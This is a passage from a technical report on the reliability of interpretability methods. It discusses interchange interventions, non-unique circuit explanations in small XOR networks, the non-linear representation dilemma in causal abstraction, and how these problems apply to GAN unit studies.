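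A separate experiment on facts has a clearer weakness, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction may only produce the answer for that pair. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting each direction to many facts and testing it on others.

The rest of the dispute is about what counts as a real representation. Wu and colleagues compare the small network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, and see no reason to call either one false. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in that network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles. But they reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP neurons with the residual stream.

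The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70% of predictions by patching the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% by patching that layer's MLP neurons. They traced the signal mainly to the layer's attention block, where patching any single head flipped no predictions. A researcher can avoid the misleading MLP result by also patching the whole component and removing the direction's disconnected part.

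### Several explanations of one small network

Even when an intervention uses only active parts of a model, other explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

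Researchers commonly use two strategies. In one, they find a circuit that reproduces the model's output and then interpret its neurons. In the other, they propose an algorithm and look for neurons that play the role of its variables. They test the second strategy by measuring interchange intervention accuracy. To do this, they give the neurons their values from another input, change the algorithm's variable in the same way, and check how often the model and the algorithm produce the same output.

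Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the XOR network's output without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Both algorithms tested as explanations reached 100% accuracy, and each could be assigned to more than one set of neurons.

A simpler XOR network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let its inputs be a and b, and let it compute

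h = max(0, a + b)

g = max(0, a + b − 1)

y = h − 2g

We can interpret h as "a OR b" and g as "a AND b" if we count any value of at least 0.5 as 1. The output could then be "h AND NOT g" or "h XOR g". The two formulas disagree only when h is 0 and g is 1, which no input produces.

An interchange intervention can distinguish "h AND NOT g" from "h XOR g". Taking h from the input (0, 0) and g from (1, 1) gives y = 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0. With these values, "h AND NOT g" is also 0, but "h XOR g" is 1. Interventions can rule out explanations that observation can't, though Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations can remain even after every possible interchange.

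Some of these alternatives conflict more seriously than others. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If one layer computes "a OR b" and the next only copies it, an intervention at either layer could have the same effect, and a researcher might accept both locations. Two algorithms that combine the inputs differently are harder to reconcile.

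Because the search was exhaustive, the alternatives aren't the result of a poor search method. The results don't show how many alternatives a language model would have, since such a search is impossible there. Yavuz has a related finding in larger networks, the Qwen models, where non-overlapping sets of neurons can change an answer, but this doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is only to predict or control a model, any explanation that does so reliably may be enough, but they suggest stricter criteria or several different kinds of test for understanding how the model works.

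### Maps that can fit any algorithm

So far, each variable of an algorithm has corresponded to a set of neurons or a direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if this correspondence can be any function. They studied causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects.

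The researcher chooses a reversible map φ that converts a layer's activations h into an equally long list of new variables. To intervene, the researcher computes φ(h), replaces the variables assigned to one step of the algorithm, and reverses the map to get activations again. DAS uses a linear φ, in practice a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

Without such a restriction, φ can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Suppose a layer only copies its inputs a and b, and later layers compute XOR. Define

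φ(a, b) = (a XOR b, b)

This map can be reversed, because a = (a XOR b) XOR b. Take the input (1, 0), for which φ gives (1, 0), and replace the first variable with its value for the input (1, 1), which is 0. The new variables are (0, 0), the reverse map returns the activations (0, 0), and the later layers output 0, which is the XOR of 1 and 1. The output matches in the same way for every pair of inputs. The layer therefore passes the test for having already computed XOR, although only φ has computed it.

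Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, there is some φ that aligns the two. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so φ can compute the algorithm's variables from the activations. Another is that, for every possible output, there are activations from which the later layers produce it, so the reverse map can give activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires.

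They found such maps in practice too. In one experiment, small networks had to decide whether two pairs of items were either both equal or both unequal. With nonlinear maps, even networks with random weights reached more than 80% accuracy. With linear maps, the first layer had seemed easiest to align with the proposed algorithms, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

Nonlinear maps reached 100% on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, so a perfect score is possible even when the model hasn't learned the algorithm. The maps also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

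Restricting φ makes the claim informative again. The strictest rule gives each variable its own set of neurons. Allowing linear maps is less strict but still prevents φ from doing arbitrary computation. Both rules depend on assumptions about how networks represent information, and there is evidence that some concepts aren't represented linearly. If researchers allow nonlinear maps to capture those concepts, they have no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

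As training progressed in their experiments, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score. This suggests a partial check, which is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights. If the trained model scores much higher, the alignment depends on something it learned, but algorithms other than the proposed one might still fit.

### Which of these problems affect GAN studies

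The problem of location also applies to GANs. Hase and colleagues measured the mismatch only in transformers, but they list the 2020 studies by Bau and colleagues on units and on rewriting among the work their findings may affect. In a Progressive GAN, information about a tree has to pass through every layer, so ablating tree units in layer 4 doesn't show that this layer has a special role. To show that it does, a researcher would need to search other layers just as thoroughly and find that ablating the units there works less well.

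A GAN can also have dormant routes, especially with insertion. A unit that is always near zero in ordinary images could still produce doors when forced to a high value. The church generator's tree units aren't all dormant, because ablating them removed over half of the tree area. Disconnected directions are less of a concern in a GAN than in an MLP block. Progressive GAN halves its channels only when it quadruples the number of grid positions, so it has no comparable loss of dimensions before the final conversion to colour.

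Méloux and colleagues demonstrated competing algorithms only in small networks that compute logical functions. GANs probably have competing sets of units as well, since the kitchen generator often produced large windows while its best window unit was inactive. So even if a search finds 20 effective door units, 20 others might work just as well.

Overly flexible maps are least of a problem for the GAN experiments in this report. Bau and colleagues set channel values directly, and their search adjusted only one weight per channel, so the method could add little computation that might be mistaken for the generator's. In addition, the proof by Sutter and colleagues is about networks that choose from a set of answers, and it would need adapting for networks that produce images.
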